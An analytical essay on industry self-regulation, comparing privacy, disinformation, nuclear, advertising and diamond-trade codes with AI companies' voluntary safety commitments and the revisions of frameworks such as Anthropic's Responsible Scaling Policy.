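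Gellman and Dixon, writing for the World Privacy Forum, a consumer group, count any scheme that disappeared as a failure. That is a reasonable test of durability but a poor measure of how well members complied while a scheme lasted. The NAI itself still operates and requires its members to take part in its self-regulatory program.

### Why Do Not Track failed

Do Not Track was a signal that a browser could send to websites, asking them and their advertisers not to track the user. It did not block tracking, and companies were free to ignore it, so it could protect people only if advertisers agreed on how to respond.

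In 2010 FTC staff said that either legislation or strong self-regulation could create a Do Not Track mechanism. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, formed a working group on it that first met in September 2011. The group included advertisers and privacy advocates and tried to decide by consensus. Two years later its 110 members had still not agreed on what "tracking" meant, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Advertising Alliance Leaves Do Not Track Group*.

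The definition determined how much money advertisers would lose. In July 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which represented the main advertising associations, proposed that companies receiving the signal limit how long they kept the addresses of the pages a person had visited, but still be allowed to record the person's presumed interests, such as travel. Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013) explains that the DAA was responding to growing use of the signal, which Microsoft had switched on by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertisers could lose far more money from an opt-out that comes with a popular browser than from one that few people find.

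The working group rejected the proposal. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy advocate, quit that month, and the DAA followed in September. In its resignation letter, which AdExchanger printed in full in *Ad Industry Consortium Quits ‘Do Not Track’ Group*, the DAA accused a chairman of abandoning the W3C's procedures. It also argued that the W3C was suited to technical questions, not public policy, and that the DAA's own opt-out program, whose icon appeared with over a trillion ads a month, was already helping consumers.

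The complaint about procedure had some merit, since Mayer had also criticized the lack of clear rules for making decisions. But better rules would not have removed the conflict of interest. Advertisers stood to lose money under any standard strict enough for the privacy advocates, and they could keep tracking users while the talks were deadlocked. The advocates could withhold their consent, but that did not hurt the advertisers, whereas a strike or lockout can hurt both sides when Danish pay talks fail.

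The NAI later gave up on the talks too. Jia (2019) announced for the W3C that its working group had closed because "adoption has not proceeded".

California later gave a similar signal legal force. Its privacy rules require businesses to treat the Global Privacy Control, which a browser can also send automatically, as a request not to sell the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. Companies could evidently respond to such a signal once ignoring it became expensive.

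### Rights groups on the board

In 2008 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative with human rights groups, academics and investors to deal with government demands for users' data. Yahoo had earlier given the Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison a journalist, Shi Tao, and members of Congress had criticized American internet companies over their work in China. The initiative's member companies promise, for example, to interpret government demands narrowly and to challenge those that appear unlawful.

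Companies hold half the seats on the board and the other three groups share the rest, so the companies can't rewrite the rules on their own. Outside assessors periodically examine each company's procedures and a sample of real cases. The company chooses its assessor from a list approved by the initiative. The board then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to comply and improving over time. In the first full round, published in January 2014, the board found all three founding companies compliant.

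The assessors could not examine the demands that mattered most to many users, because American law barred the companies from disclosing secret national security orders. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had belonged to the initiative since its launch, left in October 2013, four months after Edward Snowden's first revelations about American surveillance. It said it could no longer sign joint statements when the companies could not speak freely about surveillance.

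The foundation was well organized and had a stake in the promise, but it couldn't tell when a company broke it. Its departure did the initiative little visible harm, much like Greenpeace's departure from the Forest Stewardship Council, and several telecommunications companies joined in 2017. The member companies had not chosen the secrecy, and several went to court in 2013 for permission to publish more about the orders.

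The threat of law can't do much to make companies keep a promise to resist governments, because governments want them to give in. The initiative has lasted without that threat, but outsiders can't tell how well the companies kept their promise when the demands were secret.

### A pledge for an election year

Outside groups had no seats in the AI Elections Accord. In February 2024, at a security conference in Munich, 27 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, made eight commitments to counter deceptive AI content about elections. They promised, among other things, to detect it and to tell the public about their work. No outsider received a right to enforce these commitments, or the voluntary ones that AI companies had made at the White House in 2023.

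The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, had praised the accord. A year later the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared three occasions on which the signatories could report their progress:

| Who asked | Signatories that answered |
|---|---|
| Senator Mark Warner, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, May 2024 | 85% |
| The accord's own website, September 2024 | Fewer than half |
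| The Brennan Center, December 2024 | 12 of 27 |

Companies may have answered Warner because a senator can call hearings and write laws. But he also asked before the American election, when the subject was more pressing, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to his position.

The answers covered about two-thirds of the eight commitments on average, and many were vague. Stability AI, for example, offered its membership in another industry initiative as evidence of cooperation. The Brennan Center accepted each company's account without checking it, so a company that didn't report may still have acted, and one that did report may have exaggerated. The accord provided for no audits and set no common measures.

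The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election in 2024, but that doesn't show that the accord worked.

### Europe's disinformation code

The European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as a voluntary scheme, and a stronger version followed in 2022. The 2022 version has 44 commitments on matters such as political advertising, fact-checking and researchers' access to data, and companies choose which to accept. The largest platforms report on their progress every six months. Fact-checkers and campaign groups can also sign the code.

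The companies' reports contained little information about results. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) compared the reports of Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok with a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries. On three commitments to fact-checkers, no company's compliance rated better than "partial", and Microsoft's was "low" on all three. Fact-checkers rarely learned whether their work had led a platform to label a post or show it to fewer people, though they rated their partnerships with Meta and Google as good or fair. The survey covered only 50 partnerships, and fact-checkers have an interest in closer ties with platforms, but the companies' own reports also lacked figures on what platforms did with the fact-checks.

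Twitter left the code in 2023, the year after Elon Musk bought the company. Leaving carried no penalty. But a few months later, Twitter became subject to the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that requires very large platforms to reduce the risks they create for society. Platforms that break the law can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

In February 2025 the European Commission agreed to make the code a benchmark for judging whether platforms comply with the DSA. Kroet (2025) reported that the code would cover all the major platforms except X, formerly Twitter. Since July 1, 2025, independent auditors have had to check each year whether platforms keep the commitments they have accepted. Platforms must respond to an auditor's criticisms within a month.

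The companies reduced their commitments before the change took effect. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared the commitments that 11 of their services accepted in 2022 with those they accepted in January 2025.

| Part of the code | Measures available | Average accepted, 2022 | Average accepted, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 12 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
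| Political advertising | 28 | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Support for researchers | 14 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Monitoring of the code | 13 | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| Whole code | 132 | 76.8 | 52.8 |

Google's search engine and YouTube dropped every fact-checking measure, as did Microsoft's Bing and LinkedIn. Google, Microsoft and TikTok abandoned the measures on political advertising, arguing that they ban such ads. Democracy Reporting International, a signatory of the code, replied that a ban also needs enforcing and that it had found political actors evading TikTok's ban during Romania's elections. Every platform withdrew from a commitment to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers requesting data.

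LinkedIn said that fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks, although its own risk assessment rated election misinformation a high risk. It cited "auditing challenges" as a reason for dropping some other measures, which suggests that the prospect of audits influenced its decision. TikTok kept some fact-checking commitments on condition that similar platforms did the same, so one company's withdrawal could trigger another's.

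American politics may also have played a part, but it doesn't explain the pattern of cuts well. In January 2025, just as Donald Trump was returning to office, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States. Yet Facebook and Instagram cut their European commitments by only about 15%, while Microsoft's services cut theirs by more than half.

The cuts may have harmed users less than one would expect from the numbers. *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), by the European fact-checkers' network EFCSN, complains that some platforms had for years ignored the commitments they were now formally giving up. If so, the platforms will comply with a higher share of the remaining commitments largely because the code now requires less of them.

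The DSA still limits what a company can gain by leaving the code. Under the American deception rule, a company that withdraws a promise is usually no longer bound by it, but a platform that rejects part of the code must still reduce the risks of disinformation under the DSA and show that its own measures work at least as well. The Commission can also count an unexplained refusal to take part against the platform. X left the code but remains subject to the DSA, and in December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

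It is too early to judge whether audits have improved the platforms' conduct. The first reports since the change appeared in March 2026 and cover the second half of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). Groups outside the industry are still joining the code, including the French climate information group QuotaClimat in October 2026. They can collect evidence and pass it to the Commission, but only the Commission can impose a fine. Botan wants fact-checkers to share in enforcement, and wants mandatory rules to replace the platforms' voluntary commitments to them.

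## Which industries have regulated themselves without an organized opponent?

The groups that cared most about the technology industry's codes could not penalize companies for breaking them. American nuclear operators, advertisers and diamond dealers also face no union or campaign group that can enforce their private rules, yet those rules have lasted for decades and firms mostly follow them. These three trades are the best evidence that self-regulation can hold without a counterparty.

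### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company responsible for running or building a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had been a member since. Members fund INPO through dues and elect its board, which consists of utility executives. Outsiders sit only on an advisory council.

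About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 INPO staff and experienced operators on loan from rival utilities evaluates each plant. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and training, and judge whether managers put safety first. Their standards often go beyond what the law requires. INPO then gives the company's chief executive a score from 1, for an excellent plant, to 5, for one whose safety margin has shrunk substantially.

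INPO keeps its scores from the public but shows them to other chief executives. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a history of INPO, describes closed meetings at which its president showed executives each company's latest results by name. Attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations is mandatory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The chairman of one large utility said there that he always knew what was going on at his nuclear plant, but knew less about two of his coal-fired units.

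Embarrassment among peers did little to cut pollution under the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, but companies in that program graded themselves, while nuclear executives face a score that people from outside their company have worked out on site.

INPO has since added continuous monitoring. Its staff have tracked plant data between visits since 2014, looking for early signs of decline, according to INPO's part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO can put the weakest plants under "Special Focus" and require them to carry out a recovery plan. Companies can also compare their reactors with the rest of the industry on a shared platform, as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

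### Why one operator fears another's accident

According to INPO's 2007 account, its founders acted because "all nuclear utilities are affected by the action of any one utility." A second meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against every plant in the country. Nuclear operators had stronger reasons to act than chemical companies, many of which relied on others to protect their shared reputation.

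Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, every nuclear reactor operator in the country must contribute if an accident does more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor, so a company with four reactors could owe over $600 million for an accident at another company's plant.

Another is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures the plants themselves. It is a mutual, so its policyholders own it and share its losses. Its members have told INPO to let NEIL read their evaluation reports, which NEIL checks for anything that might make a plant uninsurable. Federal rules require operators to carry property insurance, so a company that lost its cover could have to shut down. INPO can suspend a member that refuses to fix serious problems, which would limit the member's access to insurance. As of 2007, INPO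 had never needed to suspend a member.

NEIL has a stake in safety, can see a breach, can impose a heavy cost and is organized enough to act. The only reason not to call it a counterparty is that it belongs to the companies it insures. If all of them wanted laxer standards, no independent owner would object. In practice, each company wants the others to be careful because it would help pay for their accidents.

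Insurers don't always make their customers safer. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) notes that some have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged superficial compliance. He thinks insurers have most to offer against rare catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer, and he favors specialized mutuals for these. He works for a company that insures AI systems, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but NEIL fits his argument well because its owners would pay for any risk it underpriced.

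A nuclear operator also can't escape its industry's rules by resigning from its association, because it needs insurance and a federal license for a plant it cannot move. A chemical company that resigned from its own could go on making chemicals.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's greatest success came at Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. According to Rees, INPO had criticized the plant privately for years, and the company's executives had done little about it.

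In early 1988 INPO's president went directly to the company's board, told it that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and blamed senior management. The company's president soon resigned and its chairman retired early. A trade body had helped remove the leaders of one of its own members, which the chemical association never came close to doing.

However, INPO's private criticism achieved little while the plant was running, and the board acted only after the regulator closed it. A closed reactor earns nothing, and its owner has to buy electricity elsewhere. The directors already had reason to stop this loss, and they probably learned from INPO's letter whom to blame for it.

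INPO still works closely with the NRC. It encourages plants to let NRC staff read their evaluations on site, and if it learns of a defect that a company must legally report, it has to make sure someone reports it. But outsiders can't check INPO's work. The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of Ralph Nader's consumer group Public Citizen, sued the NRC for its copies of INPO reports and lost in 1992.

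### How much safer did INPO make the plants?

INPO's own figures show large improvements. In the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to a seventh of their earlier level.

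Every US nuclear operator joined INPO, so there is no group of non-members to compare. The NRC also deserves some of the credit, because it tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Better-run plants also make more money, so owners had a financial reason to improve. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that moves from 63% to 91% of full output produces about 2.5 million more megawatt-hours a year, worth about $74 million at $30 per megawatt-hour. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that output rose by about 10% at plants whose owners began selling power in competitive markets, a change unrelated to INPO.

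INPO's inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football almost through the steel lid of the reactor. The corrosion had gone on for years while both INPO and the NRC were visiting the plant. INPO then had every American plant study the case, and its teams checked that they did. The NRC fined the owner more than $5 million.

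Still, no American plant has had another accident like Three Mile Island, and INPO has survived for 47 years without weakening its rules. Nuclear power is therefore an example of an industry whose own body detects bad conduct and acts on it, though it had the backing of a strong regulator and a law that made each company liable for the others' accidents.

### Advertisers complain about their rivals

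The advertising industry set up the National Advertising Division in 1971 to judge whether national advertisements are truthful. BBB National Programs, the nonprofit that also runs the children's food advertising code, now operates it. A company that thinks a rival's advertisement is misleading can file a challenge. The advertiser must then produce evidence for its claims, and the division's lawyers decide whether the evidence is good enough. If it isn't, they recommend that the advertiser change or drop the claim. Either side can appeal to a review board.

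The division can't fine anyone. When an advertiser refuses to take part or to follow a decision, BBB National Programs refers the case to the FTC, which considers whether to act.

Competitors bring most of the cases in advertising self-regulation. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 143 closed cases, 10% more than the year before. Competitors brought 106, the division opened 34 after its own monitoring, public interest groups brought three, and consumers brought none.

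Leaving out reviews of earlier decisions and cases that the division closed without ruling, exactly 100 remain:

| Outcome in 2025 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence supported the advertiser's claims | 6 |
| Advertiser changed or dropped its claims | 58 |
| Some claims stood and others had to change | 28 |
| Division referred the case to the government | 8 |

The division also carried out 24 compliance reviews, which check whether an advertiser has done what it agreed to do. Four ended in a referral, but this one-in-six rate can't be applied to all advertisers, because reviews tend to concern cases in which someone has complained again. The large majority of advertisers seem to accept the result, but these are the scheme's own figures, and a company that agrees to change one advertisement can still make a similar claim in the next.

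Telephone companies show both the strength and the limits of the arrangement. AT&T or Verizon challenged T-Mobile in 11 of the closed cases. Four of those were compliance reviews of earlier decisions, and one new case went to the government. T-Mobile answered most of the complaints but continued to give its rivals grounds for new ones.

Competitors have a strong financial reason to enforce the rules. If a false claim about a mouthwash takes $5 million of sales from another brand, that brand will pay lawyers to challenge it, whereas each buyer has lost only a few dollars and may never find out. The rival could also sue in federal court, but that takes longer and costs far more than using the industry's own process.

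Competitors have little reason to object when a practice hurts the public but not them. If every maker of a supplement exaggerates its benefits equally, none gains by complaining. The same is true of candy advertisements that persuade children to eat more candy. The division's own monitoring is meant for such cases, and in 2025 it concentrated on health claims, debt settlement companies and artificial intelligence. Monitoring accounts for only about a fifth of the division's decisions.

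The law firm Davis+Gilbert's *Inside NAD 2025* (2025) describes the FTC as an important backstop to the National Advertising Division's authority. The industry also has a motive to keep regulating itself, since self-regulation can "help reduce the risk of more burdensome government intervention," according to BBB National Programs' *Cross-Border Industry Self-Regulation*.

### A handshake among diamond dealers

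Diamond dealers enforce their rules largely without the state. In *Opting Out of the Legal System*, Bernstein (1992) studied the Diamond Dealers Club in New York, where members sell one another valuable stones on credit and close each deal with a handshake and a traditional Yiddish blessing. A dishonest buyer could take the stones and never pay.

Diamond dealers who join the club promise to take their disputes to its arbitrators instead of to court. Courts are slow, their hearings are public, and they often can't compensate a dealer for the profit he would have made from a stone. The club's arbitrators know the trade and keep their decisions secret as long as the loser pays. If he doesn't, the club posts his name and picture and tells diamond exchanges around the world, and nobody will then sell to him on credit.

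Klein and Leffler's arithmetic can be applied to a diamond dealer who earns $200,000 a year from his reputation and discounts next year's money by 10%. His future earnings are worth $0.2 million × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9), or $1.8 million, so he will not steal a $500,000 parcel of stones. The calculation works because news of the theft would reach all his trading partners. Many New York dealers also belonged to the same Orthodox Jewish communities, so a cheat could lose his standing there as well as his business.

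Even here the state plays some part, since a court can enforce an arbitrator's award, but the picture on the wall seems to have mattered more. The dealers weren't trying to prevent a new law, and no regulator was waiting to take over.

### Is the threat of law doing the work?

A rival explanation is that firms regulate themselves when they expect to face something worse if they don't. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, model this as a bargain between a regulator and a polluter over how much pollution the firm will cut. Both sides know the probability that the legislature will force a cut by law if they fail to agree.

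Suppose the law would require a cut of 100 tons and would cost the firm $120,000 a ton, or $12 million. Under a voluntary deal, the firm could choose its own methods and pay only $100,000 a ton. If the chance of a law is 50%, refusing a deal costs the firm $6 million on average, so it will accept any cut up to 60 tons. A regulator who cares only about tonnage can expect 50 tons by waiting, so it will accept no less than that. They will settle between 50 and 60 tons.

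| Chance of a law | Least the regulator will accept | Most the firm will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 tons | 12 tons |
| 50% | 50 tons | 60 tons |
| 90% | 90 tons | 108 tons |

In Segerson and Miceli's fuller model, the regulator weighs the benefits of a cut against its costs, but the lesson is similar. A voluntary agreement can achieve as much as a law, or slightly more, when the threat of a law is strong and the regulator bargains well. When the threat is weak, both sides may prefer a deal that achieves very little. The regulator may accept it knowingly, because a poor deal can be better than a small chance of a good law.

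The bargain also depends on the threat lasting, as the decline of the advertising networks' privacy code suggests.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a public that must pay to organize before it can win a law. Firms can clean up just enough that organizing isn't worth the cost. Suppose a law would be worth $15 million to the public and a campaign for it would cost $10 million, so the public will campaign. If the industry first makes voluntary cuts worth $6 million to the public, a law would add only $9 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. The public then keeps its $10 million instead of campaigning, and the industry avoids the law.

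"Self-Regulation and Social Welfare" (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) tested whether firms restrain themselves more where people can organize more easily. It compared releases of toxic chemicals in American states between 1988 and 1992, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how easily people could organize. Firms reduced their releases faster in states where more people belonged to such groups. Those states probably also have tougher inspectors and different industries, so the result doesn't show that membership caused the reductions. But it suggests that opponents may influence firms by being able to mobilize, even if they never bargain with them. If so, firms adopted some codes that seem to have no counterparty because opponents could have organized, though they haven't needed to.

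### Watching matters more than threatening

A threat may persuade a firm to make a promise but do little to make the firm keep it. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) followed American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had joined a federal program that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, and Short and Toffel examined which of these plants went on to comply better.

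Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and also when they had joined without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

Toffel and Short's earlier paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found the same divide. Plants that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the evidence was strong only for plants with clean records. Regulators also inspected self-policing plants less afterwards, which is a problem because the two papers together suggest that inspection is a large part of what makes companies keep that commitment.

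In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, Short says activists can supply "another set of eyeballs". This supports a weaker version of the case for counterparties, in which outsiders help by watching even if they can't punish anyone themselves.

The threat of law could explain self-regulation in nuclear power and advertising, where a federal agency backs the private body, but not among diamond dealers. It also doesn't explain why INPO did so much better than Responsible Care, since chemical executives feared new laws too. The nuclear and chemical industries differed more in who would bear the consequences of a member's failure.

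### Harm to insiders and harm to outsiders

The diamond trade, advertising and nuclear power have regulated themselves without an organized opponent. In each, the people who write the rules are among those harmed when someone breaks them, so they want the rules enforced. When a diamond dealer cheats, another dealer loses money. A misleading advertisement takes sales from a rival, and a reactor accident costs every other operator money. The same was true of the City of London's Takeover Panel, whose rules protected the investors who helped to write them.

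The diamond trade offers a close contrast because the same exchanges faced harm to dealers and harm to outsiders. In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars with diamonds. Exchanges that could ruin a dealer over an unpaid debt took no comparable action against traders who bought these stones, because the victims were African villagers and not other dealers. The campaign group Global Witness publicized the trade in 1998. The exchanges did not resolve to expel members who dealt in conflict diamonds until July 2000, when the United Nations was imposing sanctions and campaigners were threatening the gem's romantic image. Governments then set up the Kimberley Process, an international certificate scheme that began in 2003.

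The exchanges always had the means to punish, but they had no reason to until outsiders gave them one. Similarly, the American chemical industry's code seems to have reduced accidents, which were expensive for companies, but not toxic releases, which mostly harmed the neighbors.

Insiders still have to keep one another from free-riding. Each nuclear operator would like the others to be careful while it saves money, so INPO needs inspectors, scores and leverage through insurance. Shared harm gives an industry a motive to set up this kind of enforcement, but expulsion must also hurt, as it does for a dealer who can no longer buy on credit.

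Law can give an industry a reason to regulate itself by making it pay for harm to outsiders. Suppose a safety measure costs a reactor $3 million a year and prevents $10 million of expected damage, of which operators as a group would bear $2 million. Operators have no reason to require the measure of one another unless the law makes them pay for more of the damage, such as $5 million. The Price-Anderson Act's shared liability works this way, but it also caps what the industry owes, so others bear any damage beyond the cap.

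These cases refute the strict claim that self-regulation always needs an organized counterparty. They are much weaker evidence that self-regulation would work in an industry whose mistakes would mainly hurt outsiders. The diamond dealers' club, the purest case of private enforcement, protected only the dealers.

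## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

Diamond dealers police one another because a cheat harms other dealers, but the worst accidents that AI companies promise to prevent would mainly harm people outside the industry. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could kill people who had never used it. The first major promises date from 2023, so it is too early to judge how well they will last over decades, but companies have already rewritten several.

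### Promises without penalties

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, and to share what they learned with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The other commitments included rewards for reporting flaws, ways to identify AI-generated content, and public reports on what models can do.

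Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the commitments carried no penalties and that nobody was responsible for monitoring them. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available.

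In May 2024, sixteen companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework, its policy for handling dangerous models, by the next summit in February 2025. Each also promised to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

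The governments that received these promises had no contract to enforce, unlike the Dutch government, which had its environmental covenants. Each company also wrote its own framework and could rewrite it, so the frameworks are unilateral codes even though the companies promised governments they would publish them.

### What the companies disclosed

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. They looked for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cutoff.

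Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged a little over half.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to disclose anything. A company may protect its model weights well but not describe how, because the details could help a thief. The commitment to protect weights also made little sense for signatories that hardly develop models of their own. A zero therefore doesn't prove a breach, and a company could score well by publishing a policy that its staff ignore.

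The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and they may have been doing much of this work before they signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they have done about each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway. Such reports would help with the problem Downs and colleagues identified in treaties, where high compliance can mean that the treaty required little.

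### Anthropic's promise to pause

The frameworks contain more specific promises than the White House commitments, so outsiders can follow one of them from version to version. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model became dangerous enough, for example by being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would have to stop training or deploying such models.

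The policy always had an exception, which grew broader over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, quotes the relevant footnotes. The table compares the policy's three main versions.

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fell short of what its models required | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
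| 2.0, October 2024 | Whenever its safeguards fell short of what its models required | A competitor had reached the same level of danger, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | When it had a clear lead in highly capable models, or when all its close competitors had strong safeguards | None needed, because the promise already depends on competitors |

The first exception covered a situation that might never arise, but the second covered any careless competitor, which was much more likely with several companies racing. Anthropic said that if it used the second exception, it would press the American government to regulate. The second version also let the company wait up to six months between full evaluations of its models, instead of three.

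The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It moved stronger protection against hackers working for governments into the recommendations. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals on which it would grade itself. It must have an outside expert review a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

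No outsider had to agree to these changes. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. The company doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep it, so it did not break the promise. A company can always withdraw a promise made in a unilateral code. Anthropic concedes in the new policy that the situation the policy was designed for, in which a careful company stops while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

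### Could one company have paused alone?

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused while the others continued, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in the announcement that accompanied the policy. Its researchers had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Even an extensive laboratory trial, however, had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped in 2023. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards. According to a report by the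 research organization RAND, security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

The main argument depends on how much Anthropic's research and example reduce the risk from other companies. Nobody has measured this, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to overestimate it. Suppose, for illustration, that four companies each add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster. If Anthropic stops, its own point disappears, but the other three lose its influence. If that influence had been reducing the risk from each of them by 0.4 points, their combined risk rises by 1.2 points and the overall risk rises by 0.2. If it had been reducing the risk from each by only 0.2 points, the overall risk falls by 0.4.

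The competitive pressure is real. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, even though all would gain if they cooperated.

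Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to Anthropic's new policy but came to see it more favorably. They think it is better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company won't honor. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model was dangerous, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The company did not lower any existing safeguards, and the new reports give outsiders more information.

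They also criticize Anthropic, arguing that a pause would have shown it took the danger seriously and might have prompted others to act. They warn that rivals that modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's might now weaken them without publishing anything extra in return. If collective action is the problem, they say, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. They add that it could have bound itself in ways that don't depend on competitors, for example by guaranteeing a minimum number of safety staff or requiring the board to approve the release of its most capable models.

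Williams and Freund were less troubled than other critics, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. If other specialists shared that view, the promise was weaker than it appeared. But many people had understood it as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

### Retreats at other companies

OpenAI revised its own framework in April 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons. That pledge did not depend on competitors' safeguards, but Google could drop it just as easily.

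The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, under 37 headings in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Five companies also answered a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, choosing how much weight to give each heading, and the institute averaged their grades.

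| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also saw a common pattern of companies no longer holding themselves to strict rules unless their competitors follow similar ones. If every company makes its safeguards depend on the others', one careless company can release all the others from their promises.

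The index also records what looks like a clear breach of the Seoul commitments. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) signed in 2024, but more than a year after the deadline, neither had published a safety framework. The institute identified no penalty for this beyond its own low grades.

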